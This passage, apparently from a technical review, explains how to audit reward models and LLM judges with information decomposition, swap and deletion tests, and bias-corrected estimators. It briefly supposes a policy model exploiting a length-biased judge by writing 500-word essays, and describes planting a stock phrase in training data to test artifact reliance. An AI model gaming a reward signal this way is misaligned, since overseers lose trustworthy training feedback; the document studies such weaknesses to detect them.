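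Giving every input equal probability makes sense for a few switches but not for text, since almost all possible strings are gibberish. An auditor has to choose a realistic set of prompts instead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable intervention requires assumptions about the system. They also warn that their figures for an air-pollution forecaster describe the trained model and not necessarily the atmosphere. This matters less in an audit, which studies the trained model itself.

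In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) argues that a causal decomposition must rest on interventions, because the joint distribution of observed variables does not determine causal effects. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) instead works from observed variables and splits their influence on a future state into the same three components. The mimic judge supports Jansma's argument, because on the 1,000 natural items it has the same joint distribution as the prompt-following judge. Any method that uses only that distribution must therefore give the same result for both judges.

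Results from interventions still depend on the mix of inputs. Jansma measures an input's causal power as the largest change in the average outcome that setting it can produce, and defines two inputs' redundancy as the smaller of their powers. Suppose 90% of prompts ask for long answers. Moving the longer response from second to first place then raises the prompt-following judge's probability of choosing "first" from 0.1 to 0.9. Changing only the request has no average effect, while setting both inputs can change the probability from 0 to 1. By this measure, the response pair has a unique power of 0.8, and the synergy is 0.2. With an even mix of requests, the unique power is 0 and the synergy is 1. Jansma finds the same sensitivity in logic gates, where an exclusive-or can be mostly redundant or fully synergistic depending on how often its inputs are on.

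### Which data to use

Natural data has the advantage of describing the judge in use. If people who write in French keep receiving failing scores, it hardly matters to them that the judge's scores depend only on the response. Crossed data would hide the link between their prompts and the failures. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that an observational method can expose bias in a model that relies on proxies for a feature its builders removed. Crossed data can also exaggerate faults that have no practical effect, such as odd preferences between two pasta recipes as answers to a tax question.

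Crossed data shows what the judge responds to. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, hypothetical loan applicants changed the features that an attribution method ranked highest. Their predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one, which had given credit to features the model did not use. Chen and colleagues conclude that most explanations of a model should be true to the model.

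For judges, the natural distribution also changes, because a language model trained to earn high rewards will produce responses that the original data did not contain. If it starts to answer short requests with 500-word essays, the mimic judge will prefer the longer essay each time, while the prompt-following judge will prefer the shorter one. No one could have predicted this difference from the two judges' records on the original data.

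An auditor therefore needs crossed data to tell whether a verdict depends only on the response. Small edits are the best starting point, because the combinations stay plausible and an unchanged verdict is easy to interpret. Random prompts can then help find kinds of dependence that the edits missed, if the auditor checks how much of the variation is noise.

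## Direct tests of whether judges use the prompt

Researchers have tested real judges by swapping the prompt, deleting it, and training new judges that depend on it more. They mostly report reward gaps and accuracies instead of bits. Their results are still relevant to the response-unique part and the synergy, the two parts that remain when a judge chooses between randomly ordered responses.

### Swapping the prompt

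Mao and colleagues swapped the prompts for QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and its gaps stayed centred on their original values. They tested it on two of the datasets its developers had trained it on.

They regard the stable gaps as a serious flaw, because such a model may choose wrongly when a familiar response answers a new prompt. A stable gap for a single pair is harder to interpret. If one response is garbled, it should lose under every prompt, so a stable gap is correct.

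A stable average also doesn't show how much the prompt matters. Suppose a pair has a gap of +3 under one prompt and −1 under another, equally likely prompt. The average gap is 1, but the first response wins 95% of the time under one prompt and 27% under the other. If every pair behaved like this, the response-unique part would be 0.036 bits and the synergy 0.407 bits. With gaps of +4 and +2, the response-unique part would be 0.639 bits and the synergy 0.032 bits, because the judge clearly prefers the same response under both prompts. Anyone who repeats the swap test should therefore also count how often the preferred response changes.

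### Splitting the reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues went on to split each reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. The reward gap then splits the same way:

Δr(x,y₁,y₂) = Δr₁(x,y₁,y₂) + Δr₂(y₁,y₂).

Here Δr₂ is the prompt-free gap. The equation alone doesn't determine Δr₂, because one could move any function of the responses from one term to the other. Mao and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry rule to turn each term into a random preference label, and they impose two conditions. The label from the prompt-related term must share no information with the model's prompt-free label, which they draw using the win probability averaged over prompts. The label from Δr₂ must share as much information with the model's prompt-free label as with the model's actual label. This second condition always holds if Δr₂ depends only on the responses.

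A useless solution also meets both conditions: an infinite prompt-related gap, which makes the labels constant. To exclude it, Mao and colleagues maximise the entropy of the prompt-related label. They prove that a split is optimal if it satisfies

E[σ(Δr(x,y₁,y₂) − Δr₂(y₁,y₂))] = ½

for every response pair, where the average runs over the prompts that go with the pair. In other words, once the prompt-free gap is gone, neither response has an advantage on average. Other splits can meet the information conditions too, for instance by favouring one response in some pairs and the other in equally many similar pairs. The balance within each pair is what fixes the answer.

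The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so there is exactly one solution, and a binary search finds it. In the example with gaps of +3 and −1, the equation is

½σ(3 − Δr₂) + ½σ(−1 − Δr₂) = ½.

If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the search starts with the interval from −10 to 10. At the midpoint, 0, the left side is 0.61, which is too high, so the solution lies between 0 and 10. At 5, it is 0.06, which is too low, so the solution lies between 0 and 5. The search keeps halving the interval until it converges on 1. The prompt-free gap is therefore 1, and the prompt-related gaps are +2 and −2. The method requires no second model, but it requires the reward gap under several prompts for each pair.

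The ordinary average is also 1 in this example, but the two can differ sharply. Mao and colleagues describe a response that scores a million points under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, and a rival that scores 0 under that one prompt and 1 under the rest. The average gap is 999 points in the first response's favour, although the rival is better 99.9% of the time. The prompt-free gap is about −1, which correctly ranks the rival higher.

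The prompt-free gap is zero for every pair exactly when the response-unique part of the decomposition in bits is zero, because the left side of the balance equation is just the pair's average win probability when Δr₂ is 0. The prompt-related gap is zero everywhere exactly when the synergy is zero, provided that the verdict follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The sizes are less simply related. A prompt-free gap of 1 goes with 0.036 bits in the first example, and prompt-related gaps of ±2 go with 0.407 bits.

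Mao and colleagues warn that the additive form may not suit every reward model, so the two values may not match the true ones. They therefore don't use the prompt-related reward as a score. When they tried the method on an artificial model that multiplies a length factor by a quality factor, the split was imprecise, but most pairs whose preferred response was shorter still had smaller prompt-free gaps. The balance equation has a solution whatever the model's structure, so the search succeeds even when the additive form is wrong.

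### Training judges to depend on the prompt

In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to separate the same two influences. They distinguish a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, from an artifact, which depends only on the responses. These roughly match synergy and response-unique information. If the two always favor the same response in the training data, ordinary training can't determine which of them drives the preferences.

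To fix this, they borrowed responses from other examples. They labelled a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. The ties push the response-unique part towards zero on random prompts, because a pair that ties under most prompts has an average win probability near one half. But a judge can satisfy both rules just by checking whether a response is on topic, so it has to learn finer distinctions from the original pairs.

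Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then used each reward model to pick the best of several new responses, some with the phrase. The robust model picked responses with the phrase less often than the standard model did. This directly tests response-only influence, but it covers only one artifact, which the researchers chose.

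Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to choose training examples. At each step, their algorithm calculates this gap between the preferred and rejected responses, trains on examples where it is small or negative, and returns the others to the pool. They tested the method with a one-billion-parameter reward model on two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset.

In the first version, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for these pairs and fell for the rest, so the measure detected the planted bias. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response first, average accuracy was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the paper's method.

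The second version included reversed copies of some examples, with an added request for the longest or shortest possible response. A model that used the request could have learned both preferences. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap instead favoured the responses people had originally rejected. Accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the reversed copies. The new method reached 51.6%. Contrasting prompts in the training data were evidently not enough to teach a model this small to use the prompt.

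A newer method measures how well a prompt can be recovered from a response. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. They trained it on four responses to each prompt, on the theory that what the responses share reflects the request, while quirks such as wordiness vary. They then added the difference in reconstruction error between the two responses in each preference pair to the Bradley-Terry training loss.

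The decoder preferred an original response to a wordier or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But given one response that people had preferred and one they had rejected, it picked the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. So how well a response reveals its prompt is different from how good it is. It is also a property of the texts, not of any judge, so it can't show whether a judge uses the prompt.

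Lu and colleagues also tested the finished reward model on pairs of lengthened responses, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. It preferred the on-topic response 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a standard model. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Both responses were judged against the same prompt, so a judge that ignored the prompt could still prefer the on-topic one for being more coherent. Showing the same pair with a prompt that suits the drifting response would distinguish use of the prompt from a preference for coherence.

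The table compares average RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, with equal weight for the benchmark's four categories.

| Source | Base model | Standard training | RRM | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 80.6 | 84.2 | n/a |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama-3, 8 billion | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2, 9 billion | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
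| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2 billion | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.6 |

The training data differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Lu and colleagues' headline result, a rise from 83.22% to 86.83% for the larger model, is weighted toward larger categories. With that weighting, RRM outperforms their method on the smaller model.

More dependence on the prompt is not always an improvement, and the averages also hide some losses. RRM's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. With Lu and colleagues' method, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. They explain that the right response to a harmful request is to decline it, but a refusal can look off topic.

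RewardBench measures agreement with labels, so a model could also improve its score by getting better at judging responses without the prompt. None of these works reports how much the synergy rose. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the model's internal representation into factors that are allowed to affect the reward and factors, such as length, that are not. This differs from separating the prompt's influence from the response's, because a feature of the response alone can be a legitimate reason for a higher reward.

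### Deleting an input

The easiest way to test a language-model judge that gives no numerical reward is to leave out part of its input. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) did this on seven public benchmarks in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They compared a "blind" judge, which lacked the material that a text was supposed to respect, with the same model when it had that material. Depending on the benchmark, the material was a source document, background knowledge or the instruction itself.

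Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was far less accurate without the document than the cheapest judge was with it.

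An input can affect a judge's verdicts and still make them less accurate. In a question-answering test, removing the question raised a blind judge's balanced accuracy by 0.145. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then mark down anything different, although the instructions in the two tests were also worded differently.

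An irrelevant input can have a large effect too. When the judge received another item's source document, false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. A decomposition in bits would count both this effect and correct use of the source as dependence on the source.

Mistakes by a judge that has not seen the instructions can also spread to responses revised using its feedback. In one experiment, a language model revised its responses to follow such a judge's feedback, and the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was simply told to revise, the share rose to 87%.

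Deleting the prompt does not measure synergy, because it puts the judge in a new situation. Synergy compares the judge's verdicts under each prompt with its average over prompts, so it does not depend on what the judge does when the prompt is missing. For example, when 90% of prompts ask for long answers, the prompt-following judge has a synergy of 0.469 bits. Deletion changes 10% of its verdicts if it picks the longer response when the prompt is missing and 90% if it picks the shorter one, even though its behaviour on real prompts is the same in both cases.

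Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict how individual items would behave using information-theoretic quantities, such as the entropy of a question's possible answers. All of these predictions failed or found nothing. The four with explicit failure criteria had rank correlations between −0.10 and +0.02, when success required at least +0.15 to +0.30. One reason is that most questions had the highest possible value of the entropy measure. These quantities were not parts of a verdict's information, so the failure is not direct evidence against PID, but it does suggest caution about using information measures to predict which items a judge will get wrong.

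### Main effects and interaction

Statisticians have a simpler way to separate the same influences when the output is a number. If prompts and response pairs are independent, as in fully crossed data, one can write the reward gap G as

G(x,y) = μ + A(x) + B(y) + C(x,y).

Here μ is the overall average, A(x) is how far the average for prompt x departs from μ, and B(y) is the same for response pair y. These are the main effects. The interaction, C(x,y), is whatever remains. The three varying terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

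Var(G) = Var(A) + Var(B) + Var(C).

If the order of the responses is random, each gap is equally likely to have either sign, so μ and A(x) are both zero. The variance then has only two parts, a response effect and an interaction, which are analogous to response-unique information and synergy, respectively.

For the toy judges, let L be +1 if the prompt asks for a long answer and −1 if it asks for a short one. Let P be +1 if the longer response comes first and −1 if it comes second. Each variable is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The length judge has a gap of 3P, and the prompt-following judge has a gap of 3LP. The third row below is the reward model that gives 3 points for being longer and 3 for having the requested length. The last row is the example with gaps of +3 and −1.

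| Reward gap | Response variance | Interaction variance | Response-unique bits | Synergy bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3P | 9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 3LP | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3P + 3LP | 9 | 9 | 0.187 | 0.301 |
| P + 2LP | 1 | 4 | 0.036 | 0.407 |

The two methods agree on the pure cases but not on the mixtures. In the third row, the model gives both rules equal weight and the variances are equal, but synergy exceeds response-unique information. The methods differ because bits depend on win probabilities, which hardly change once a gap is large.

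The same calculation can be applied to the probability that a language-model judge answers "first". For the mixed judge, which follows length half the time and the prompt half the time, this probability is ½ + ¼P + ¼LP. The two equal coefficients show how often the judge uses each rule, which can't be read from its parts of 0.189 and 0.311 bits. This works only because the judge uses no other rules.

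The methods can also disagree about absolute scores. For the reward model that gives 2 points if the prompt is about coding and 1 point if the response has the requested length, the prompt's main effect has a variance of 1 and the interaction has a variance of 0.25, so the prompt alone accounts for 80% of the variance. In the information decomposition, each part is 1 bit, because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

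A main effect of the prompt cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, but it can still be useful for selecting responses across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses across many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise comparisons, even though such training leaves the prompt's effect unconstrained. The prompt-unique part of an absolute score is therefore not necessarily an accident of training.

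Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also propose rescoring responses under wrong prompts and recording how far the scores fall. This is a reasonable check on absolute scores, but it can mislead someone auditing preferences, because if both responses' scores fall by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change.

### Shapley interaction values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an outcome among the inputs that contributed to it. One adds the inputs in every possible order and gives each input the average change it causes. If v(S) is the outcome with only the inputs in S known, the prompt's value is

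φ(X) = ½[v(X) − v(∅)] + ½[v(X,Y) − v(Y)].

The Shapley interaction value measures what the two inputs do together beyond their separate effects:

v(X,Y) − v(X) − v(Y) + v(∅).

Suppose v is the reward gap averaged over any unknown input, and the prompt-following judge is given a request for a long answer with the longer response first. The gap is 3 when both the prompt and the response pair are known and averages 0 if either is unknown, so the interaction value is 3. The ordinary Shapley values are 1.5 each for the prompt and the response pair. A judge that added 1.5 points for each input separately would get the same Shapley values on this item, so these values can completely hide an interaction.

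For independent inputs, this interaction value is the term C(x,y) from the variance decomposition, so it describes a single comparison and has a sign. For the reward model with a gap of 3P + 3LP, the interaction value is +3 when the longer response comes first and the prompt asks for a long answer. It is −3 when the prompt asks for a short answer, because the request cancels the advantage of length. With more inputs, such as a rubric, the interaction value for two of them is a weighted average over every combination of the others.

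One can also use mutual information as the outcome, with v(X) = I(X;V) and v(∅) = 0. The interaction value is then Syn − Red, the negative of co-information. The prompt's ordinary Shapley value is Unq(X) + ½Red + ½Syn. When a judge chooses between randomly ordered responses, the redundancy is zero under most definitions, so the interaction value equals the synergy.

Kumar and colleagues calculated ordinary Shapley values for the share of errors that a judge found, testing every combination of three additions to its input (the question, the source and a list of requirements). The source accounted for the whole improvement of 0.322. The list removed the most false alarms, while the question neither helped the judge find errors nor reduced false alarms. The prediction that the source would matter most failed in their planned analysis, which also varied the type of judge. There, the type of judge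 received 0.181 and the source 0.105. Shapley values depend on which alternatives the researcher includes, just as the parts of an information decomposition, measured in bits, depend on the choice of prompts.

### What bits add and what they lose

Information can be measured in bits for any verdict, including a letter or category that has no natural average. Bits also make reward models with different scales comparable. If one model's rewards spread over 3 points and another's over 300, their variances are little help in determining which model's choices depend more on the prompt, whereas bits measure that dependence directly. They also show how much of the verdict is noise.

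The main information that synergy leaves out is the direction of the effect. A judge that always picks the response with the wrong length has 1 bit of synergy, the same as the prompt-following judge. Variances also leave out direction, because they square the effects. The signed interaction values do distinguish the two judges, because they have opposite signs, and so does accuracy on labelled pairs.

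Measuring in bits also hides differences in reward that barely affect the verdict. If a prompt changes the reward gap between two responses from 6 to 12, the favoured response wins more than 99% of the time in both cases, and the synergy is close to zero. This hardly matters to someone who uses the judge only to choose between responses, but it can matter a great deal when a language model trains on the rewards themselves, because the model then has a much stronger incentive under one prompt than under the other. An auditor of a reward model used for training should therefore report the signed gaps alongside the bits.

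## Estimating the parts when verdicts are discrete

An auditor can query a judge as often as the budget allows, which few other users of PID can do with the systems they study. For a reward model, the auditor can compute the exact probability of each verdict with the Bradley-Terry rule. For a language-model judge, the auditor can read the probabilities of the possible answers if they are available, and otherwise has to estimate them by repeating each query and counting the verdicts. A judge that writes an explanation first has to be queried repeatedly in either case, because its verdict depends on which explanation it wrote.

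### Crossed data with known probabilities

Suppose an auditor scores n response pairs under m prompts each. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability of "first" for pair i under its prompt j, averaged over both orders if the judge has a position bias, and let q̄ᵢ be the average of qᵢⱼ over the m prompts. The estimates are

Total = H(V) − (1/nm) Σᵢⱼ h(qᵢⱼ)

Unq(Y) = H(V) − (1/n) Σᵢ h(q̄ᵢ)

Syn = Total − Unq(Y).

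With random order, H(V) is 1 bit. The estimator needs no clusters and no search over distributions.

The total has no systematic error, because it averages exact values over a random sample. The response part does have one, because q̄ᵢ comes from only m prompts. Let p be the pair's true average probability and Var the variance of the probability across prompts. If the auditor draws the prompts independently, q̄ᵢ scatters around p with variance Var/m. The entropy curve h bends downwards, so the average entropy of the scattered values is lower than h(p). The curvature at p is −1/(p(1 − p) ln 2), which gives

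E[h(q̄)] ≈ h(p) − Var / (2m p(1 − p) ln 2).

The estimator therefore overstates the response-unique part by about the last term, and understates the synergy by the same amount.

For example, if the probability of "first" is 0.25 under half of the prompts and 0.75 under the other half, p is 0.5 and Var is 0.0625. With 10 prompts per pair, the error is about 0.018 bits, so a true synergy of 0.189 bits is estimated as 0.170 on average. With one prompt per pair, as in natural data, q̄ᵢ equals qᵢ₁, so the estimated synergy is exactly zero.

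To the same approximation, the synergy is Var/(2p(1 − p) ln 2). The estimator therefore recovers a fraction 1 − 1/m of the synergy, and multiplying the estimate by m/(m − 1) removes most of the error. In the example, this raises the estimate from 0.170 to 0.189. For the prompt-following judge, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, the true synergy is 1 bit, and the estimate from 10 random prompts is 0.924 bits before the correction and 1.026 after it.

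The correction works badly when a few prompts have a large effect. If one prompt in a hundred reverses an otherwise certain verdict, the synergy is 0.081 bits, but using 10 prompts per pair gives an estimate of 0.046 bits, or 0.051 after correction, because most pairs are never tested with a prompt that reverses the verdict. An auditor can check the estimate by repeating the calculation with half of the prompts. If the corrected estimate changes much, the auditor needs more prompts. No correction is necessary when the m prompts are the whole set of interest, such as one request for a long answer and one for a short answer.

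Estimating each qᵢⱼ from k repeated verdicts introduces an error in the other direction. By the same curvature argument, the estimated entropy of single verdicts is too low by about 1/(2k ln 2) bits. Noise then looks like information, and most of it is counted as synergy. With 10 prompts and 10 verdicts per prompt, a judge that tosses a fair coin appears to have 0.069 bits of synergy. With one verdict per prompt, it appears to have 0.924 bits, exactly what the prompt-following judge gets before correction, so one random verdict per input can't distinguish a judge that follows the prompt from one that ignores all its inputs.

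### Tables of counts

The crossed estimator covers preferences in random order. For grades, verdicts with ties, or records of a judge that is no longer available, the auditor must choose a PID measure and apply it to a table of how often each combination of prompt, response and verdict occurs. Full texts rarely repeat, so the auditor first groups them into clusters or describes them by features such as topic and language. Putting the observed frequencies directly into the formulas gives a plug-in estimate.

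Plug-in estimates of information are too high on average, because chance fluctuations in a finite sample look like dependence. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated the leading terms of this bias. If the source has K values, the verdict has S values, and every combination can occur, the leading term for N items is (K − 1)(S − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

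Suppose a judge decides 1,000 items by coin toss, and the auditor sorts the prompts into 10 clusters and the responses into 10 clusters. Each source alone appears to carry 0.0065 bits about the verdict. The two together have 100 combinations and appear to carry 0.071 bits. If no part is negative, the redundant and unique parts can account for at most 0.013 bits, so at least 0.058 bits must be synergy. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) gives the bias of co-information as −(L − 1)³/(2N ln 2) bits when every variable has L values and there are N items. With enough clusters, an auditor who relied on raw co-information would therefore tend to find synergy in any judge.

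*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) examines sampling bias for BROJA, minimum specific information and the smaller-of-two-informations rule. When each source has R values, the bias of the synergy grows as S × R²/N, and the bias of the redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. An earlier abstract from the same group, *Finite-sampling bias correction for discrete Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), reports that the bias of the unique parts falls between the two. With three sources, such as a prompt, a rubric and a response, the bias of the information that needs all three grows as S × R³/N.

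Lorenz and colleagues tested two corrections for the bias caused by limited samples. Quadratic extrapolation recomputes the parts on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve in 1/N, where N is the number of samples, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. Shuffle subtraction randomly reassigns the verdicts, recomputes the parts, and subtracts the average result. Extrapolation tends to leave the synergy slightly too high, while shuffling tends to leave it too low because it removes the sources' information about the verdict, which is when the bias is largest. A weighted average of the two did best. With 512 samples, it was accurate for up to six values per variable, compared with two for plug-in estimates. The corrections apply to the synergy and the mutual informations, and the remaining parts are calculated from the basic equations, so the parts still add up.

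Both corrections worked well when N exceeded 4 × S × R². For a two-way verdict (S = 2), this means more than 800 items for R = 10 clusters per source, 3,200 for 20 and 80,000 for 100. Meeting this threshold does not mean an auditor can skip the correction. Three sets of brain recordings met it easily, and their uncorrected synergy was still far too high.

| Recording | Target values | Values per neuron | Samples (mean) | Minimum under the rule | Excess synergy before correction, relative to corrected value |
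|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 2 | 3 | 140 | 72 | 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 12 | 2 | 870 | 192 | 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 399 | 2 | 43,092 | 6,384 | 800% |

In the first and third recordings, synergy exceeded redundancy before correction but not after. Gaussian estimators have the same weakness. In *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026), correction cut one mean synergy estimate from 73.4 to 23.6 bits. Lorenz and colleagues call their methods heuristic and do not guarantee the sign of the remaining error. The open-source toolbox MINT, described in *A Toolbox for Robust Estimates of Multivariate Information from Neural Data*, includes the corrections.

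### Computing the BROJA measure

Once the auditor has a table, a single search gives all of BROJA's parts:

maximise H_Q(V|X,Y)

subject to Q(x,v) = P(x,v), Q(y,v) = P(y,v) and Q(x,y,v) ≥ 0.

This problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. It is still awkward to solve numerically, because the objective is not smooth where some probabilities are zero, and the solution often lies there. For example, the solution for the AND judge is the matched judge, which assigns zero probability to a permitted request paired with an unsound response.

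Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2018), in *BROJA-2PID*, rewrote the problem as a cone program, a form of optimisation for which specialised solvers exist. The solver also works on a second, "dual" problem whose value bounds the answer from the other side, so the gap between the two values limits how wrong the solution can be. The program matched the known parts of standard logic gates to about nine decimal places in under a millisecond. On random distributions, it found the optimum in at least 99% of cases at every size. When it failed, the gap was very large, but it could still return a decomposition, so an auditor should check the gap before using the parts. Problems with up to 18 values for each of the three variables took less than 50 minutes on one processor core.

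Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, solved the same problem with an estimator called CVX, which also uses standard conic solvers and handles about 100 values per variable. In most audits, sample size will be a tighter limit than the solver, since 100 clusters per source would require 80,000 items.

### What clustering does to the parts

Liang and colleagues also tested how much information clustering preserves. They generated artificial data in which two high-dimensional sources shared some hidden variables, and made the label depend only on those. The true redundancy was 0.58 bits, but CVX estimated 0.16 bits of redundancy and 0.05 bits of synergy. When the label depended only on combining the sources, the true synergy was 0.56 bits, but CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy, although there was no redundancy. CVX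 correctly identified the largest part in both cases but greatly underestimated its size.

Liang and colleagues attribute the stray synergy to noise in the labels, but imperfect clusters can also produce it. Suppose a judge fails every exchange in French, half of the exchanges are in French, and the prompt's cluster and the response's cluster each indicate the language correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The full texts share 1 bit of redundant information about the verdict. Each cluster carries 0.531 bits about the verdict, and the two together carry 0.742, because two clusters identify the language more reliably than one. BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.211 bits of synergy, even though the judge never compares the prompt with the response.

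Coarser prompt clusters can only lower I(X;V|Y). Coarser response clusters can raise or lower it. For the mimic judge, they made its use of the responses look like dependence on the prompt. More clusters preserve more detail but increase the sampling bias. It is sensible to form the clusters without looking at the verdicts, and to report corrected parts for several numbers of clusters, because a result that appears at only one setting deserves little trust.

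Each feature must also come from a single source. "Has the requested length" depends on both the prompt and the response. If an auditor treats it as a feature of the response alone, the prompt-following judge's full bit of synergy will be counted as response-unique information.

Discontinuous measures are also unsuited to samples. For the judge that uses only the prompt's language, a mismatch in one exchange in a thousand cut the common-variable redundancy to 0. A sample of 1,000 exchanges has a 37% chance of missing every such mismatch. Auditors whose samples missed them would report roughly 1 bit, the others would report 0, and neither group could tell from its own data that the estimate was unreliable.

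### Intervals and shuffled controls

A crossed audit with 1,000 pairs and 10 prompts per pair produces 10,000 verdicts, but they are not independent. If each pair has its own randomly drawn prompts, the auditor can calculate the synergy for each pair separately and treat the pairs as the sample. If the synergy values have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√1000, or about 0.01 bits.

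Using the same prompts for all pairs is riskier. Suppose an auditor draws 10 prompts from a population in which half ask for long answers, and uses them for every pair. In 11% of such draws, at least eight prompts ask for the same length. The prompt-following judge then appears to have 0.278 bits or more of response-unique information, although the true value is 0. Adding pairs doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same for every pair.

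When verdicts share prompts, the auditor should resample whole prompts and whole pairs together, keeping all the verdicts for each. This form of the bootstrap shows how much the parts would vary with a different selection of texts. Resampling repeats some prompts and omits others, so it lowers the estimated synergy again, for the same reason that a small m does. The resampled values are therefore best used to set the width of the interval, with the corrected estimate at its centre.

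A shuffled control shows what the estimate would be if the prompt had no effect. For crossed data with repeated verdicts, the auditor pools all the verdicts on a pair and randomly reassigns them to its prompts. The response-unique part stays the same, and any remaining synergy is an artefact. The coin-tossing judge has about 0.069 bits of synergy both before and after shuffling, so subtracting the shuffled value leaves nothing.

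In an audit, the shuffled control has to scramble the verdicts, because giving a response pair another pair's prompt and asking the judge again is the experiment itself. Mixing inputs was a suitable control for the coherence of an argument in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), which used a language model's word probabilities to decompose the information that two premises in a student essay give about the claim they support. Real premises had 0.63 bits of redundancy per token, compared with 0.12 for 1,625 combinations of claims with premises from other essays.

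*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* applies a standard significance test for tables of counts to I₃, the information in a three-way table that its two-way tables do not imply. If there is no such information, 2N ln 2 times the estimate of I₃ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are found by subtracting one from each variable's number of values and multiplying the results. For a preference in random order, the prompt can matter only through a three-way interaction, so this tests for any synergy. With 1,000 independent verdicts and 10 clusters per source, there are 81 degrees of freedom. The estimate then averages 0.058 bits when the prompt has no effect and must exceed 0.074 bits to be significant at the 5% level. If some cells of the table are nearly empty, the test needs exact or simulated probabilities instead of the chi-squared approximation.

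### Comparing one judge with another

Two judges can give considerations the same relative weights and still have different parts. The reward model that gives 3 points for being longer and 3 for having the requested length has 0.187 bits of response-unique information and 0.301 bits of synergy. If every reward shrinks to a sixth of its size, these parts fall to 0.039 and 0.041 bits, although the relative weights haven't changed. Dividing by the total doesn't remove the difference, because the synergy's share also falls, from 62% to 51%.

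Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, found the same effect in Gaussian systems, where added noise alone could turn a mostly synergistic system into a mostly redundant one. Their remedy is to compare each system with random systems that have the same total information:

1. Calculate the total and the parts for the system of interest.
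2. Generate a random system, adjust its noise until its total matches, and calculate its parts.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report the percentile of each observed part among the random ones.

For reward models, an auditor could draw random weights for length and for the requested length, then scale the rewards until the total matches. If both weights come from the same normal distribution, the example model's synergy is at the 50th percentile before and after the rewards shrink.

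Liardi and colleagues applied the method to brain recordings under three psychedelic drugs. When they divided by the total, the drug effects found by two PID measures had correlations between −0.44 and 0.49. When they used null models, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.79. However, the percentiles depend on which random systems the researcher considers plausible, and they are not amounts of information, so an auditor should report them alongside the values in bits.

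### Artificial judges

Auditors can test the whole procedure most directly by running it on judges whose parts they already know. Goodall and colleagues trained small transformers on logic gates, confirmed that each had learned its gate with more than 95% accuracy, and then applied their decomposition. They measured more than 0.8 bits of synergy for the exclusive-or and almost none for a gate whose inputs were copies of each other.

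Logic gates are too easy to serve as the only test. CVX recovers the AND gate's parts to two decimal places, but it missed most of the information in Liang and colleagues' high-dimensional data. Artificial judges for an audit should therefore use the same prompts, responses, clusters and number of queries as the real one. The estimator should find no synergy for a length judge and no information of any kind for a coin-tossing judge. A mimic judge tests whether the crossed prompts separate the request from the responses written for it.

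Testing the audit on judges with weak synergy shows how small an effect it can detect. For example, a judge that follows the prompt 5% of the time and otherwise picks the longer response has 0.025 bits of synergy when half of the prompts ask for long answers. If the audit can't distinguish this judge from one that always picks the longer response, then finding no synergy in a real judge doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

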